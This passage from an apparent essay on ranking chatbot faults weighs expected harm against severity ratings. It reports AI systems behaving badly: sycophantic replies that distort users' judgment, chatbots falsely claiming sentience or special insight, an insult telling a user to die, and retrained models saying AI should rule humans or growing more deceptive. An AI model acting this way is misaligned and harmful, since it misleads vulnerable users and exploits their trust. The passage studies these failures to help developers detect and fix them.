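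The formula adds up user groups separately because the same words can harm some users much more than others. Suppose 100,000 people read the grandiose claim, and it harms 50 (5%) of the 1,000 who are prone to psychosis or mania and 50 of the other 99,000. If each harm in the first group is ten times as serious as one in the second, the total is 50 × 10 + 50 × 1 = 550 units instead of 100. For the insult to match that total, each harm it causes would have to be 110 times as bad as a mild harm (1 unit).

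Grandiose claims may reach the users most inclined to believe them. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots were more likely to claim or imply sentience soon after a user had treated them as a person. If so, a developer who assumed an average audience would underestimate the damage.

The chance of harm is the hardest number to estimate. If the claim harmed one reader in 20,000 instead of one in 1,000, it would harm five people, as many as the insult. A trial with 1,000 readers would be too small to distinguish between these two rates. For most faults, developers will have to use a range of estimates and check whether their ranking stays the same across that range.

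Which fault to fix first also depends on how much harm a fix would prevent. Filters might catch 90% of open insults, because they contain recognizable words, but only 5% of mild grandiose claims. They would spare 4.5 people from the insult and 5 from the claim. If the insult filter were cheaper, it would be better to build it first, even though the grandiose claim does far more harm overall.

### Catastrophe, disrespect and warning signs

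One good reason to pay extra attention to severe output is that a single message could contribute to a death, and no number of minor annoyances seems to outweigh that. A developer may also reasonably, out of caution, give catastrophic harm more weight than it would have in a simple average.

This is a strong argument for giving great weight to the size of the harm, but a weaker one for giving great weight to the rating. Suppose that one insult in 10,000 contributes to a death, but only one grandiose claim in a million does. In the 100 million conversations, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 from the insults and 0.1 from the claims, so the claims are still the greater danger even if only deaths count. Most of the best-known real cases of severe harm involved warm chatbots, so they don't support the assumption that the worst-looking output causes the worst outcomes.

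Some extremely worded output could obviously lead to catastrophe. Gemini's "Please die," for example, could have reached a suicidal person. A high severity rating is useful here because it can prompt people to ask who else might see such a message. The possible catastrophe makes finding the cause more urgent, but it doesn't make any particular cause more likely.

Another argument is that an insult wrongs a person whether or not it harms them. If Vidhay Reddy had laughed at Gemini's message, Google would still have supplied a product that called him a stain on the universe. On this view, all 100 insults in the example count, not just the five that did damage. Wording is also better evidence of disrespect than of harm, because contempt is partly in the words themselves.

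A developer can accept this argument and still keep it out of the harm estimate, because a wrong that hurts nobody is a separate reason to act. A score that combined wrongs with harms couldn't be checked against what happens to readers. The argument also applies to more than insults. Falsely telling someone that you have special insight into their life exploits their trust, which is arguably disrespectful too, and the chatbot in the example does it 100,000 times. Knowing that an insult is morally wrong also doesn't help an engineer find what produced it.

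The best argument for taking rare, extreme output seriously is that it may be a sign of a wider change in the model. Betley and colleagues' model produced answers saying that AI should rule humans after training that had nothing to do with that subject. Those answers revealed a change that tests of its coding would have missed. Across 104 combinations of a model and a training dataset, Domingues and colleagues compared the rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions with changes in eight kinds of behavior, including deception, sycophancy and abuse. The rate was strongly correlated with the average change (0.84).

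The rate was a poor guide to what had changed, however, so a model that never says anything shocking can still have serious faults. Among pairs of retrained models with identical rates, 68% differed substantially in at least one behavior. The rate accounted for 79% of the variation in anti-human statements but only 43% for sycophancy and 28% for deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the eight questions but still increased discrimination.

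False alarms are also possible. Gupta and colleagues trained a model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Another study found about the same rate after training on deliberately flawed code. Extreme answers may therefore show that training has disturbed a model, but not that it has acquired a harmful disposition.

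Bayes' rule shows how much a warning might be worth. Suppose that one model update in 100 introduces a broad fault, and that tests turn up an extreme answer in 80% of faulty updates and 5% of sound ones. After such an answer, the chance of a broad fault is:

0.01 × 0.80 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

Most of these alarms would be false, but an alarm raises the chance of a fault from 1% to 14%. If an undetected fault would harm 1,000 people, investigating could spare about 140 people on average, provided the developer can find and fix the fault. The insult in the earlier example harmed only five people directly, so heeding it as a warning could prevent many times more harm than it caused. Grok's posts in July 2025 led to such an investigation, and xAI traced the behavior to a few lines of instructions that affected many other replies.

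How often the output appears matters much less here than in the harm estimate. Engineers may learn little more from ten insults with the same cause than from one insult that they can reproduce.

### What scores of wording miss

Most objections to severity ratings arise because raters see the words but not the people harmed or their situations. Perspective gives a sentence the same score regardless of who wrote it or what came before. In Jigsaw's early tests, which Hartmann and colleagues describe, it rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Scores also vary by language. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97, so a company that sorted complaints by score would neglect its Hindi-speaking users.

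A score based on wording also can't show whether the user asked for an insult, for example by requesting a roast. This makes the score a weaker estimate of harm. It is just as misleading for diagnosing the model, because an insult is a malfunction only if the model wasn't following a request for one. Showing the rater the whole conversation would help with both problems, but it still wouldn't reveal circumstances the user hadn't mentioned, such as not having slept for three days.

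Severity ratings are least useful for output that pleases people while damaging their judgment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on how sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies affect people in a conflict with someone. The table shows how much sycophancy changed participants' average ratings when the AI's style was less human-like (first column) and more human-like (second column). Each second-column figure is the first-column figure plus the paper's estimate of how much a more human-like style changes the effect.

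| Participants' rating | Less human-like AI | More human-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.43 | −1.52 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.12 | +2.00 |
| Intention to use the AI again | +0.76 | +0.22 |
| Quality of the response | +0.62 | +0.23 |
| Moral trust in the AI | +0.55 | +0.01 |

Sycophancy made people more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. With the less human-like AI, it also made them rate the response higher, trust the AI more and feel more eager to use it again. With the more human-like AI, most of that extra approval disappeared, but the effects on certainty and willingness to make peace were just as large. A developer who relied on user approval to detect harm would have misjudged the less human-like AI and noticed little about the more human-like one.

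These are intentions, and the experiment doesn't show how many people went on to lose a friend. Some participants may also have been in the right. But the effects on judgment are large, and a toxicity classifier such as Perspective, which scores text for insults, threats, profanity and sexual content, wouldn't necessarily flag a reply like "you did nothing wrong."

Sycophancy may even be more effective when it is harder to notice. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an LLM that either kept a balanced position or shifted toward the user's view, in a complimentary or a neutral tone. Shifting toward the user's view made the LLM seem less authentic and lowered trust when it was complimentary, but made it seem more authentic and raised trust when its tone was neutral. A rater looking for flattery would catch the complimentary version, which lowered trust,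 but might miss the neutral one.

A chatbot reply can be harmful without containing any flattery. For a 2026 paper on how users detect sycophancy, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana analyzed posts and comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user with anxiety wrote that when they asked for data on illnesses, which tends to make them spiral, the chatbot gave them the figures without question. Each figure could have been accurate and politely worded. Other users found exaggerated praise merely irritating, and some who were isolated or dealing with trauma sought affirmation and said it helped. So it would also be a mistake to mark every agreeable reply as harmful.

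Low severity ratings for sycophantic replies make diagnosis harder, but developers can partly solve this problem. Domingues and colleagues scored sycophancy separately, by checking whether a model endorsed a wrong answer that the user had suggested or abandoned a correct one under pressure. This kind of test can detect a change in the model even if nobody finds its replies offensive. However, it works only for questions with a known answer, and questions about a quarrel between friends rarely have one.

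### Separate rankings for harm and diagnosis

A single ranking of faults by severity would serve both purposes badly, so developers would do better to keep two. In a ranking by expected harm, a severity rating should count only as a rough first guess at the chance and size of harm, which developers should replace as evidence comes in. For instance, they could ask a random sample of consenting users what they did in the week after reading a certain kind of reply, and compare them with similar users who had not seen one. If 2% of the readers of a "mild" claim had stopped taking a prescribed medicine, compared with 1% of the others, the claim's severity rating of 2 out of 10 would no longer matter much.

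In a ranking for diagnosis, extreme wording should count heavily when nothing in the conversation invited it. Engineers could try to reproduce the reply, remove instructions one at a time, and test whether other behaviors have changed too. For the invented chatbot, two engineers might spend a few days on the 100 insults while a larger team spends months on the 100,000 grandiose claims. If both came from the same instruction to "sound supremely confident," deleting that line could fix much of each problem.
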